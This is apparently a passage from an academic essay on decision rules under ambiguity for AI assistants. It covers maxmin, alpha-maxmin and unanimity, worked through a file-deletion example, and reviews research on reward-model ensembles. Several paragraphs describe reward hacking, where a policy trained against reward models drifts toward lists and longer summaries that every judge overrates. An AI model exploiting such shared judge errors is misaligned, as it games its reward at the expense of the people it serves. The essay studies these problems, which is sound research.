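Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using real human comparisons. They had a language model write summaries of Reddit posts, chose the best by the average score of five reward models, and had a larger reward model compare these with summaries from the starting model. The chosen summaries won 90% of the time when the five reward models came from separate pretraining runs, 87.3% when only their later fine-tuning differed, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used. Taking the lowest score instead of the average did worse than the alternatives overall. But the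 differences between rules were mostly small, and on this task the cautious rules did slightly better than the average when the reward models were smaller.

The zero-point problem also arises here. Comparisons between answers to the same question determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for that question. Eisenstein and colleagues had to set this constant during training to make the minimum across models meaningful.

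Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer an explanation for the minimum's weak showing. They start with one probability distribution over the possible rewards *r* of an answer and imagine an adversary who can shift probability toward the low ones. The adversary pays a cost θ for each unit of departure from the original distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The answer's adjusted score is then

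$$\tilde r=-\theta\log E\!\left[e^{-r/\theta}\right]$$

If θ is very large, the adversary can afford to change nothing and the score is the average. As θ approaches zero the score approaches the minimum. For a bell-shaped distribution it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2θ, which is the disagreement penalty that Coste and colleagues tested. Applied to the files at *p* = 0.5, the formula gives these scores:

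| Option | Average | θ = 10 | θ = 1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 2 | −0.91 | −5.31 | −6 |
| Archive | 2 | 1.56 | −0.31 | −1 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate adversary breaks the tie in favor of Archive, and a strong one leads the assistant to leave the files alone. Hahami and colleagues point out that the minimum discards everything about the distribution except its lowest value. If four reward models score an answer highly and a badly trained fifth scores it low, the fifth score determines the result. The formula shows how extreme the assumption behind the minimum is, but it doesn't resolve ambiguity, because it needs a single distribution to start from.

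A more serious difficulty is that reward models make the same mistakes as one another. After Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against their ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. All five reward models scored these changes as improvements, so the minimum score was inflated too.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that analyzing the scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If some answers were better than anyone thought, and every judge underrated them by the full difference, the scores would be the same as if the answers were ordinary and the judges accurate. They analyze averages, but this argument applies to any rule that uses only the scores, including the minimum. They recommend outside checks that work differently from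 the judges, such as a program that verifies answers exactly.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. By the formula, if the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it only as much as averaging two independent ones.

Coste and colleagues say that taking the minimum works as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the true reward. A similar condition applies to every use of maxmin, because it protects only against the hypotheses in the set. An assistant that had never thought of hypothesis K would delete the files and consider this perfectly safe.

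Some recent work detects unfamiliar answers directly rather than through disagreement among judges. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal state on typical answers. When the network predicts poorly, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a penalty from the answer's score. They tested this with a small language model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% as the number of candidate answers grew to 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell to 81.1%.

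On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning problems far from the penalty's training data, the reward model alone ended at 1.7%, the combination at 11.0%, and the penalty alone at 22.1%. The reward model seems to have hurt performance there, since using its scores cautiously was worse than ignoring them. This method lowers the scores of one reward model, so its success is evidence for pessimism in general but not for taking a minimum.

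The minimum is still used, for example in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which applies it to a training method that needs no separate reward model. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed data set can make reward hacking worse when training continues on new answers. "Conservative" here means keeping the model close to its starting point, so the finding doesn't apply directly to maxmin, but it is a reason not to assume that caution at one stage carries over to the next.

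### The worst case for one person and for several

So far the worst case has been about what one principal might want. The same formula can also protect the worst-served of several principals. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that no single reward function can represent groups with different preferences. It learns one for each group and trains a language model to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. It justifies this with an egalitarian principle from social choice theory, citing the economist Amartya Sen.

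*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that MaxMin-RLHF performs badly when some groups supply much less data than others. This weakness is expected, because a small group's reward function is likely to be the least accurate, and it determines how the whole model is trained whenever it gives the lowest score. The paper's proposed method learns what the groups' preferences have in common and uses that to improve the estimate for each group. The paper reports better results than MaxMin-RLHF in almost all of its experiments.

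The two uses of the formula need different defenses. The columns of the file table could instead stand for two colleagues who share a drive, one who wants it tidy and one who wants everything kept. If the assistant deletes the files, one of them certainly loses 6. With a single principal, that loss was only a possibility, and evidence about her could shrink the credence set until archiving became acceptable. Evidence can't make archiving acceptable for the colleagues, because one of them loses 1 from it even if the assistant knows exactly what both want. Under maxmin, the assistant therefore leaves the files where they are.

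That outcome spares one colleague a loss of 1 but denies the other a gain of 5. The outcome would be the same if 99 people wanted a tidy drive and one wanted everything kept. An egalitarian may accept this because they think a large total benefit doesn't justify making the worst-off person even worse off. But that is a claim about fairness, which arguments about irreversible mistakes or unreliable estimates don't support. Someone could consistently want an agent to be very cautious in judging what each person wants and still want it to add up the gains and losses across people.

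Training data can blur the distinction between noise and real differences in what people want. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of their labels, which treats disagreement between annotators as noise around one true preference. Some real disagreement is surely noise, but some comes from people who want different things. If a developer trains five reward models on everyone's pooled comparisons, a low score from one model might reflect its own error or a group that would dislike the answer, and taking the minimum score treats both the same way.

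## Mixing the worst case and the best case

Under complete ignorance, maxmin has the assistant leave the files alone however much a tidy disk would be worth. If deleting them were worth 1,000 under T instead of 10, the worst case would still be −6, and the assistant would still do nothing. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, proposed a rule that counts the best case as well. The agent fixes a number α between 0 and 1 and scores each option *a* by

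$$\alpha\min_v u_v(a)+(1-\alpha)\max_v u_v(a)$$

At α = 1 the rule is maxmin, and at α = 0 the agent looks only at the best case. With the payoff of 1,000, an assistant with α = 0.9 gives Delete a score of 94.6 and deletes the files. Authors differ on which case α multiplies. Here α is always the weight on the worst case, so a higher α means more caution.

### Rules that look only at the extremes

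Hurwicz stated the rule in a three-page note for the Cowles Commission, a group of economic researchers. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a blog post that goes through his other notes from the period, argues that the weighted average was not his chief interest. He wanted to know what would commit a chooser to looking only at the best and worst cases, however she then weighed them. The post gives a simplified version of his answer, which puts four conditions on a ranking:

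- The ranking is transitive, and every option is at least as good as itself.
- An option that does at least as well as another under every hypothesis ranks at least as high, and one that does better under every hypothesis ranks higher.
- Only the payoffs matter, and not which hypothesis each payoff belongs to.
- If neither of two options distinguishes between two hypotheses, merging those hypotheses into one doesn't change how the options compare.

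Suppose there are three hypotheses. One option is worth −6, −6 and 10 under them, and another is worth 10, 10 and −6. Each option has the same value under both of the first two hypotheses, so the chooser can merge those hypotheses, which leaves −6 and 10 against 10 and −6. These are the same payoffs in a different order, so the two options are equally good. Reordering the second option gives −6, 10 and 10, which is therefore as good as −6, −6 and 10. An option worth −6, *x* and 10, with *x* anywhere from −6 to 10, is at least as good as −6, −6 and 10 and no better than −6, 10 and 10. Since those two are equally good, it is as good as both, whatever the value of *x*.

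The merging condition avoids a problem with equal credences. When the assistant split K into a sentimental version and a tax version and gave every hypothesis equal credence, the split alone changed its choice. Under Hurwicz's conditions, the split doesn't affect the choice, because the worst and best payoffs stay the same. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (2011, first published in 1972), Arrow and Hurwicz offer their conditions as a possible characterization of complete ignorance. Someone with no evidence has no reason to care which hypothesis carries which payoff, or how finely the hypotheses are divided.

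But the conditions imply that an option worth −6, 10 and 10 under three hypotheses ties with one worth −6, −6 and 10, even though the first is never worse and is better by 16 under one hypothesis. According to the blog post, requiring a strict preference in such cases contradicts the other conditions. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson independently reached similar conclusions and presents the result as an impossibility theorem. A designer could have the agent discard dominated options before applying the rule, but this would mean giving up one of the conditions that led to the rule.

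### From payoffs to expectations

An assistant with some evidence shouldn't treat payoffs as interchangeable between hypotheses, because some hypotheses are more credible than others. Pittarelli (2013), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, applies Hurwicz's rule to the range of expected values that a credence set allows, an extension he credits to another of Hurwicz's 1951 notes. Economists now usually call this rule alpha-maxmin, and Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci studied its axioms in 2004. An option's score is

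$$V(a)=\alpha\,\underline{E}(a)+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{E}(a)$$

or, rearranged, the midpoint of its range minus (α − ½) times the width of the range. An agent with α above one half takes something off for width, and an agent with α below one half adds something. At exactly one half the width has no effect.

Under complete ignorance, Delete scores 10 − 16α, Archive scores 5 − 6α, and Leave always scores 0. The assistant deletes the files if α is below 1/2, archives them if it is between 1/2 and 5/6, and leaves them alone if it is above 5/6. With *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, Delete scores 5.2 − 6.4α and Archive scores 3.2 − 2.4α. The assistant still deletes the files if α is below 1/2, but it archives them for any α above that, because Archive's score never falls below 0.8. These thresholds assume that a unit of value is the same size under T and K.

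| α | Delete and Archive, complete ignorance | Choice | Delete and Archive, *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.2 and 3.2 | Delete | 3.28 and 2.48 | Delete |
| 0.5 | 2 and 2 | tie | 2 and 2 | tie |
| 0.7 | −1.2 and 0.8 | Archive | 0.72 and 1.52 | Archive |
| 0.9 | −4.4 and −0.4 | Leave | −0.56 and 1.04 | Archive |

Under complete ignorance, the assistant switches options when 1 − α is 1/2 and 1/6, the same values of *p* at which an expected-value assistant switched between those options. Both actions do best under T and worst under K, so putting a weight of 0.7 on the worst case is equivalent to giving K a credence of 0.7. A critic could fairly say that α is simply a prior on K in this example.

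Alpha-maxmin differs from choosing with a single credence when options do best under different hypotheses. For example, Sir Percy is offered two mirror-image bets on a coin. Each has an expected value between −6 and 16 cents, so both score 16 − 22α under alpha-maxmin. If Percy's α is above about 0.73, he refuses both, which nobody with a single credence would do. If it is below that, he accepts both.

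Percy's bets also show that the rule can violate one of maxmin's axioms, uncertainty aversion. Letting a fair coin choose between the bets is worth 5 cents however the first coin landed. At α = 0.8 each bet alone scores −1.6, so Percy prefers the toss, as the axiom requires. At α = 0.3 each bet alone scores 9.4, so he prefers either bet to the toss. Certainty independence holds at every α, because mixing in a sure payoff changes the best and worst cases in the same way.

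Alpha-maxmin corrects one of maxmin's odder features, which is that only the worst case counts. A maxmin assistant that considers every *p* from 0.1 to 0.99 chooses as if *p* were 0.1, so it leaves the files alone. An alpha-maxmin assistant with α = 0.75 chooses as if *p* were about 0.32, so it archives them. Pittarelli gives a more extreme example, in which one option's expected value lies between 4.8 and 6.0 and another's between 4.7 and 950. Maxmin takes the first because its worst case is better by 0.1. Alpha-maxmin takes the second for every α below about 0.9999, and Pittarelli thinks that most people would too.

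### Separating caution from ignorance

The main attraction for a designer is that the rule seems to separate what the agent doesn't know from how it should respond to that ignorance. Evidence can shrink the credence set, which represents the agent's ignorance, while α, which sets the response to whatever ignorance remains, can stay fixed. At α = 0.9, the assistant leaves the files alone under complete ignorance and archives them once it has narrowed *p* to between 0.3 and 0.7, without any change to its instructions.

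The rule can also describe people who dislike ambiguity in one setting and seek it in another. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (Hill 2021) recalls Ellsberg's observation about two urns, one with equal numbers of balls of each color and one with unknown proportions. People tend to prefer betting on the known urn when there are two colors, but many would rather bet on a given color from the unknown urn when there are ten. Maxmin can't produce the second choice if the chooser considers every possible composition, because the worst chance of winning is then zero. Under alpha-maxmin, a bet on the unknown urn is worth a winning chance of 1 − α. Any α between 0.5 and 0.9 accounts for both choices, because 1 − α is then less than the known urn's 1/2 with two colors and more than its 1/10 with ten.

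### Different alphas, same choices

An observer may be unable to separate α from the credence set by watching the agent's choices. In the file example, an assistant with complete ignorance and α = 0.7 scores Delete at −1.2 and Archive at 0.8. A maxmin assistant that puts *p* between 0.3 and 0.7 gives them the same scores, because these are their lower expectations over that range. Hill uses the same two specifications as an illustration and notes that they agree on every option whose payoffs depend on the same two states. The observer can't tell whether the assistant knows nothing and is moderately cautious, or knows a fair amount and is as cautious as possible.

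Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021) show in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* that a person's choices determine whether α is above or below one half, but many values on the same side can fit the same choices, each with its own credence set. In the rearranged formula, an option's score depends on the midpoint of its range and on the product of (α − ½) and the width. Halving α's distance from one half while doubling the width of every option's range around its midpoint therefore leaves every score unchanged. This works only if the widened credence set contains no negative probabilities.

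Frick and colleagues show that two agents who always choose alike can stop doing so as soon as evidence arrives, so the difference between them can matter in practice. Their example has three states, and it fits the files example if K is split again into the sentimental hypothesis and the tax hypothesis. Both assistants divide whatever credence they don't give to T equally between the two versions of K. One has α = 3/4 and allows a credence in T from 1/6 to 5/6. The other has α = 1 and allows 1/3 to 2/3. They then learn that the principal keeps all her tax records elsewhere, which rules out the tax hypothesis, and each updates every credence in its set by Bayes' rule.

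| | α = 3/4, wide set | α = 1, narrow set |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in T before the evidence | 1/6 to 5/6 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Delete and Archive before | −0.67 and 1 | −0.67 and 1 |
| Credence in T after the evidence | 2/7 to 10/11 | 1/2 to 4/5 |
| Delete and Archive after | 1.06 and 1.65 | 2 and 2 |

Both assistants archive the files before seeing the evidence. Afterwards, the first still archives them, while the second finds deleting just as good as archiving. If deleting had an extra benefit of 0.1 under every hypothesis, the second assistant would delete the files after seeing the evidence and the first would not, even though they would have agreed on every choice beforehand.

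This is a problem for anyone who has to infer α and the credence set from behavior. An auditor who finds that a trained system acts like one of these assistants doesn't know what it will do after the next piece of evidence. An agent that tries to learn α by watching its principal has the same problem. A programmer who writes α and the credence set into an agent avoids it, because they can calculate what the agent will do after any evidence.

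### Attempts to pin alpha down

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci proposed deriving the credence set from the chooser's ranking of options. Some of her comparisons survive when both options are mixed with any third option, while others reverse because the third option hedges one of the two. The comparisons that always survive are those on which all the credences in a particular set agree, and the proposal requires alpha-maxmin to use that set.

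In 2011 Jürgen Eichberger and co-authors showed that the requirement is too strong when the number of states is finite. As Frick and colleagues explain, it leaves only maxmin, the opposite rule that ranks options by their best case alone, and ordinary expected utility. An example with two hypotheses shows why intermediate values of α are ruled out. An assistant in complete ignorance with α = 0.7 ranks options exactly as maxmin does with *p* from 0.3 to 0.7, so the comparisons that stay the same under every mixture are those that hold throughout this narrower range. The set derived from its ranking is therefore the narrower one, and with that set only α = 1 fits its choices.

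Later proposals add structure or information, and Frick and colleagues describe two that restrict the credence set. In Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's version, the chooser has ordinary probabilities for some events, and the set contains every way of extending them to the rest, much as Ellsberg's player knows the chance of red but not how the remainder splits. Peter Klibanoff and co-authors consider an endless series of trials that are independent and have the same chances under each candidate assignment. Neither structure suits an assistant facing a one-off question about someone's old files.

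Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, allows any credence set but fixes α in advance. For each α other than one half, Hartmann gives conditions that a ranking satisfies exactly when alpha-maxmin with that α can represent it. The method compares each option with its mirror image, the option that exactly cancels it. Take the completely ignorant assistant with α = 0.7. It scores Delete at −1.2, and it would score the mirror image, worth −10 under T and 6 under K, at −5.2. Someone who knows α can recover Delete's lower expectation:

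$$\frac{0.7\times(-1.2)+0.3\times(-5.2)}{2\times0.7-1}=-6$$

If the observer assumes α = 1 instead, the calculation gives −1.2, the lower expectation for the narrower set. Assuming α = 0.6 gives −14, which is impossible because Delete can't do worse than −6. So every α from 0.7 to 1 fits this assistant's choices, and no α between 0.5 and 0.7 does. Hartmann proves that the values that fit always form an interval of this kind, and gives a three-state example in which it runs from 5/8 to 1. The interval shows how far behavior narrows α down, but the observer still has to assume a particular α to do the calculation.

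Hill's repair adds bets whose chance of winning is known only to lie in a range, such as a bet on red from an urn of 100 red and blue balls with at least 25 of each. If the chooser is indifferent between betting on an event and betting on red, and between betting against the event and betting on blue, then she treats the event's probability as lying between 0.25 and 0.75. How she values a bet on a color from an urn of entirely unknown composition then reveals α. Someone with α = 0.7 values that bet like a known 30% chance of the prize, while a maxmin chooser values it like no chance at all.

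The method identifies both ingredients because it assumes that people have the same attitude to imprecision wherever it comes from. That assumption is doubtful for an assistant, since a principal may be relaxed about urns with unknown contents and still dislike an assistant guessing about her photographs.

Frick and colleagues keep the ordinary menu and add a second ranking that records only the comparisons the chooser considers beyond dispute. This second ranking is incomplete, and alpha-maxmin becomes one way of completing it. Together, the two rankings determine the credence set, and also α if the set contains more than one credence. Other researchers have tried to observe such an incomplete ranking by charging people a little for the right to revise a choice later, assuming that nobody would pay to revise a choice they are sure of. An agent could keep both rankings explicitly, which would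 give an auditor information that choices alone don't provide.

### Everything between the extremes

Identification is a problem for observers, but ignoring everything between the worst and best cases affects the agent's choices. For example, five reward models might rate two answers from 0 to 10. The first answer gets four 9s and one 1, and the second gets one 9 and four 1s. If the agent is completely ignorant about which reward model is right, Hurwicz's rule ties the two answers at every α. The tie is even harder to defend when the best and worst cases come from different people. For a shared drive, the rule gives each option the same score whether 99 people want the drive tidy and one wants everything kept, or the reverse.

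Supporters can reply that this is what complete ignorance means. If the agent has no reason to think four reward models are more likely to be right than one, it has no basis for counting them. One reader of the blog post on Hurwicz similarly concluded that a chooser who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way of weighing the cases in between. The reply seems sound for an agent that ignorant, but agents seldom are, and when four independent reward models disagree with one, that is evidence in favor of the four.

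With a narrower credence set, the middle payoff regains some influence, because every expected value depends on all the payoffs. In one well-studied special case, the agent starts from a single best guess at the credences and allows them to depart from it by a fixed amount in any direction. An option's score then blends its expected value under the best guess with Hurwicz's mix of its extremes. Suppose the best guess gives the three hypotheses equal credence, the two parts of the blend count equally, and α is 0.7. The option worth −6, 10 and 10 scores 1.73, and the one worth −6, −6 and 10 scores −0.93, whereas Hurwicz's rule alone tied them. But this approach requires a best guess, which the agent was supposed to manage without.

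Giving weight to the best case is also risky for an agent that searches through many options. Suppose all five reward models give one answer an 8. Four of them give another answer a 2, and the fifth, through some flaw in its training, gives it 100. With α = 0.9, the second answer scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 and wins. The best case of 950 for Pittarelli's option would be a reason to give up maxmin if that number were genuine. But when an agent searches for options that a learned model scores highly, an extreme best case is often a sign of error. Such errors don't affect the minimum unless every reward model makes them.

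### How people respond to ambiguity

If an agent should respond to ambiguity as people do, experiments on human choices might suggest a value for α. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, tried to measure α with a version of Ellsberg's urn. They used decks of cards in which subjects knew the share of red cards, while the rest could be any mixture of black and white. By varying the share of red over a series of questions, they found the share at which each subject was indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, and the share at which she was indifferent between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white".

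Someone who treats black and white as equally likely is indifferent at one third in both cases, and so is someone who follows Hurwicz's rule with α = 1/2. As α rises above 1/2, making the agent more cautious, the point of indifference falls in the first case and rises in the second. The two points are 2/7 and 3/8 when α = 0.6, and 0 and 1/2 when α = 1.

Binmore and colleagues ran three versions of their experiment in laboratories at Harvard and University College London. To prevent suspicion of cheating, they had subjects watch the experimenter count out the cards and put them through a shuffling machine. Each subject made 24 choices, and two of these, picked at random, counted for real money.

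Binmore and colleagues expected to find substantial ambiguity aversion, but mostly didn't. Treating black and white as equally likely fit about a third of the observations, more than any other theory, and maxmin did very badly. In the statistical model that fit best, subjects' underlying indifference point averaged 0.312, close to one third. Subjects gave the answer that matched their indifference point 90% of the time when that answer was ambiguity-averse, and 80% of the time when it was ambiguity-seeking. Binmore and colleagues conclude that a modest aversion exists and that the data are inconsistent with Hurwicz's rule with α well above one half.

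These results differ from earlier work partly because aversion is defined differently. Many studies use a single comparison, and commonly report that 60–70% of subjects avoid the ambiguous bet. If Binmore and colleagues had used only the choice between red and black, 53% to 73% of their observations, depending on the version, would have looked strongly ambiguity averse. The second comparison removed much of this apparent aversion. Responses also changed significantly between the first two versions, which offered the same bets in different words ("not-red wins" and "black and white"). The subjects came from different laboratories, so the wording may not be the only cause, but neither explanation makes α look like a stable trait. Although α is often called an index of pessimism, a standard questionnaire on optimism didn't predict ambiguity aversion.

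The identification problem limits what we can learn about α from the experiment. Binmore and colleagues assume that a subject considers every possible mixture of black and white. But a maxmin subject who believes that black cards make up between 40% and 60% of the unknown cards would have the same two indifference points as someone who considers every mixture and has α = 0.6. The experiment shows that most people choose almost as if there were no ambiguity, but not whether they perceive little ambiguity or don't much mind it.

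Other research finds that people are not uniformly averse to ambiguity. Frick and colleagues and Hartmann both cite a 2015 survey by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen on this point, and Hill cites other experimental work, including a 2018 study by Martin Kocher and co-authors. Binmore and colleagues report from the earlier literature that aversion is common when people stand to gain, but that in some studies of losses most subjects seek ambiguity. Aversion also tends to be stronger at moderate and high chances of winning, and when a bet with known odds is offered alongside the ambiguous one. A single α copied from human behavior would therefore be wrong for many of the people it was based on. Deleting files involves both a possible gain and a possible loss, so it isn't clear which experiments would apply.

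### Whose alpha

This leaves open whose attitude the agent should follow. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses the parallel question about risk, where the odds are known. Drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, it distinguishes deferring to the user's attitude, adopting one that some outside standard requires, and choosing freely among all reasonable attitudes. Deference suits what the paper calls a proxy agent, which represents its user and should act as she would. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results, and its developer can set the attitude, much as a fund manager offers savers a few portfolios and leaves out the reckless ones.

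They also ask whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake. If an adviser gambles with a cautious saver's pension and wins, she has lost nothing if her caution was only a means to having money. But if she minds the gamble itself, the adviser has wronged her despite the profit, and the argument for deference is much stronger.

Deference is more complicated when the ambiguity is about values than it is in financial advice. A saver and her adviser are both unsure what the market will do, so he can ask how she would handle that uncertainty. But when a principal knows whether she wants her old files, only the assistant is unsure. Her choices about urns or pensions may be a poor guide to how she would like someone else to act when in doubt about her wishes. The assistant could still ask her how ready it should be to act when it doesn't know what she wants. It might do better to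 ask about the files instead, though an answer about readiness would also apply to many later decisions.

If the designer chooses α, the agent doesn't need to learn anything about each principal. But the designer's interests can then influence the choice. A company that is blamed for lost files but gets no credit for tidy disks has reason to set α too high. There is also an argument for caution that doesn't depend on those interests. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Lara Buchak's view that someone who decides for a person with unknown risk attitudes should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Applied to ambiguity, this view would favor a high α until the principal says otherwise. But extending it from risk to ambiguity needs a separate argument, and someone still has to decide which values of α are reasonable.

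Clatterbuck and colleagues list several compromises between full deference and a fixed setting, including deference within limits and a default that users can partly adjust. A compromise like these seems most sensible for α, because a decision often doesn't depend on its exact value. Suppose a designer lets the principal choose any α from 0.6 to 1. When *p* ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the assistant archives the files whatever she picks. Under complete ignorance, it archives them if she picks a value below 5/6 and does nothing if she picks one above.

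## Ranking only what every value hypothesis agrees on

Expected value, maxmin and alpha-maxmin can all rank any two options or declare a tie. They need a precise credence, a lower bound on *p* or a value for α, and the agent often has little evidence for any of these. The agent could instead record only the comparisons that hold under every reasonable credence and leave the other pairs unranked.

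### The case against completeness

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann published *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. The standard theory assumed completeness, which means that a rational person can rank any two lotteries. Aumann thought this assumption, like the theory's others, was false of real people, but he also could not see why people *ought* to satisfy it. Some comparisons concern situations a person will never face, and others are too complicated for her to have an honest opinion. In his example, someone prefers cocoa to a lottery that is mostly coffee with some chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the odds are reversed. She can't say at exactly which odds she would switch, and Aumann doubted that rationality requires her to. Likewise, a computer's owner might give up her old files for a much faster machine but not for a slightly faster one, without knowing exactly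 how much faster it would have to be.

Completeness requires a person to rank every pair of options, unlike axioms such as transitivity, which require her preferences to be consistent with each other. Someone who leaves a pair unranked violates completeness but hasn't contradicted herself.

Soares's point that people eventually have to act applies here too, but what a person picks isn't necessarily what she prefers. Someone who has to choose between two careers today might choose the other one tomorrow, having learned nothing in between. Ranking and choosing are easier to separate in a machine, because a programmer can store the ranking separately from the procedure for picking an option. Aumann also showed that some calculation remains possible, because under mild conditions there is still a utility function that gives the better of any two ranked options the higher number. That function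 also orders the pairs that the person left open, so it is only one of many ways to complete her ranking.

### Unclear beliefs and unclear tastes

Truman Bewley applied the idea to ambiguity in a paper that circulated from 1986. He dropped completeness and kept most of the other axioms of expected utility. The resulting chooser has one utility function and a set of probability assignments, and she prefers one option to another only if every assignment agrees:

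$$a\succ b \iff E_c(a)>E_c(b)\ \text{ for every } c\in C$$

The unanimity rule ranks one option above another only if it is better under every credence in the set. It compares both options under the same credence each time, whereas maxmin finds the worst credence for each option separately and so may judge two options by different credences. Suppose the assistant finds an archive with quicker retrieval, worth 0.2 more than the ordinary one under both hypotheses. With *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, the quick archive is worth 1 to 3.4 and the ordinary one 0.8 to 3.2. The ranges overlap almost completely, but the quick archive ranks higher because it is better by 0.2 at every credence.

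Because only differences count, the rule avoids maxmin's trouble with zero points. Adding 6 to every payoff under K changes none of its comparisons.

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok studied the opposite case, in which the chances are known and the person's tastes are unclear. She then has a set *U* of utility functions, and a lottery *P* is at least as good as a lottery *Q* when every one of them agrees:

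$$P\succsim Q \iff E_P[u]\ge E_Q[u]\ \text{ for every } u\in U$$

Each function could represent one of several things she cares about, or one hypothesis about what she wants. Doubling all the values in one function doesn't change any comparison, so the functions don't need a common unit.

Bewley's chooser has only one utility function, so she can always rank outcomes that she is certain to get. This assumption is reasonable for Ellsberg's urn, where everyone agrees that $100 is better than nothing. But the assistant is unsure what the principal wants, and the assumption removes that uncertainty. The assistant already knows that deleting the files will leave the disk empty and that keeping them will leave it full, so if it could rank those two outcomes, it would know what the principal wants.

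One way around this is to include the principal's wishes in the description of each outcome. Ranking all such outcomes then requires a common unit for comparing a tidy owner's pleasure with a different owner's displeasure. The other way is to put the uncertainty into the utility functions, as Dubra and his co-authors do.

Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella brought the two approaches into one framework in 2012. They give axioms for a chooser who has a single probability assignment over the facts and a set of utility functions, whereas Bewley's chooser has a set of probability assignments and a single utility function. They also identify a partial form of completeness under which the gaps in a ranking can come from unclear beliefs or unclear tastes, but not both. An assistant that doubts both whether a backup exists and whether the principal wants the files may not satisfy that condition.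 It would then need a more general model, in which each candidate pairs a probability assignment with a utility function.

In the file example the facts are certain, so the second approach requires no new calculation. Each value of *p* blends the two hypotheses into a single utility function, equal to *p* times the payoff under T plus (1 − *p*) times the payoff under K. The assistant needs to check only the blends at the two ends of the range, because every other blend is a mixture of those.

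Blending, however, again requires a common unit for payoffs under T and K. If the payoffs under K were three times as large, Archive would be worth −0.6 at *p* = 0.3 and would no longer be unanimously better than Leave. Under complete ignorance, the two ends are T and K themselves, so each can keep its own scale.

### What the rule ranks in the file example

| Comparison | Difference in expected value | *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 | Complete ignorance |
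|---|---|---|---|
| Archive minus Leave | 6*p* − 1 | 0.8 to 3.2, Archive better | −1 to 5, unranked |
| Delete minus Leave | 16*p* − 6 | −1.2 to 5.2, unranked | −6 to 10, unranked |
| Delete minus Archive | 10*p* − 5 | −2 to 2, unranked | −5 to 5, unranked |

With the narrower range, the assistant can say only that archiving is better than leaving the files. Under complete ignorance it can't rank any pair.

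The two unranked pairs in the narrower case can't both be ties. If Delete were exactly as good as both Archive and Leave, then Archive and Leave would be equally good, but Archive is better.

Unranked pairs also differ from ties in that a small improvement to one option may not settle the choice. Suppose deleting the files saves the principal a storage fee worth 0.5 under both hypotheses. Delete's value minus Archive's is now −1.5 under one hypothesis and 2.5 under the other, so the pair is still unranked and would remain so unless the fee were worth more than 2. An expected-value assistant with *p* = 0.5 is indifferent between the options without the fee, so it would delete the files to save any fee.

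### From a ranking to a choice

The assistant still has to do something, and an incomplete ranking doesn't determine what. Bewley proposed inertia, which means keeping the status quo unless some option is unanimously better. If the status quo is Leave and *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, the assistant archives the files. But the result depends on what counts as the status quo. If a scheduled cleanup will delete the files tonight unless the assistant cancels it, then Delete is the status quo, and the assistant lets the cleanup run because neither alternative is unanimously better.

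Maximality treats all options alike and permits an option unless some available alternative is better under every value hypothesis. Here it rules out Leave, because Archive is better under every hypothesis, and permits both Delete and Archive.

In 1974 the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test called E-admissibility. An option passes if it has the highest expected value under at least one credence in the set. Archive passes because it is best when *p* is below one half, and Delete because it is best when *p* is above one half. Levi allowed the chooser to decide among the options that pass using further considerations, such as the worst case.

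| Rule | *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 | Complete ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia, with Leave as the status quo | Archive | Leave |
| Maximality | Delete or Archive | Delete, Archive or Leave |
| E-admissibility | Delete or Archive | Delete, Archive or Leave |

Maximality and E-admissibility agree in this table, but they can disagree when there are more options. Suppose the assistant could also delete half the files and archive the rest. This split is worth the average of Delete and Archive minus 0.1 for the bother, which is 7.4 under T and −3.6 under K. At every credence, either Delete or Archive is better than the split, so the split isn't E-admissible. Maximality permits it because neither Delete nor Archive is better at *every* credence. At *p* = 0.3 the split is worth −0.3 and Delete −1.2, and at *p* = 0.7 the split is worth 4.1 and Archive 3.2. E-admissibility seems right here, since the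 assistant knows that one of the other two options is better, but not which. The disagreement disappears if the assistant can toss a coin between deleting and archiving everything, because the toss is better than the split by 0.1 at every credence.

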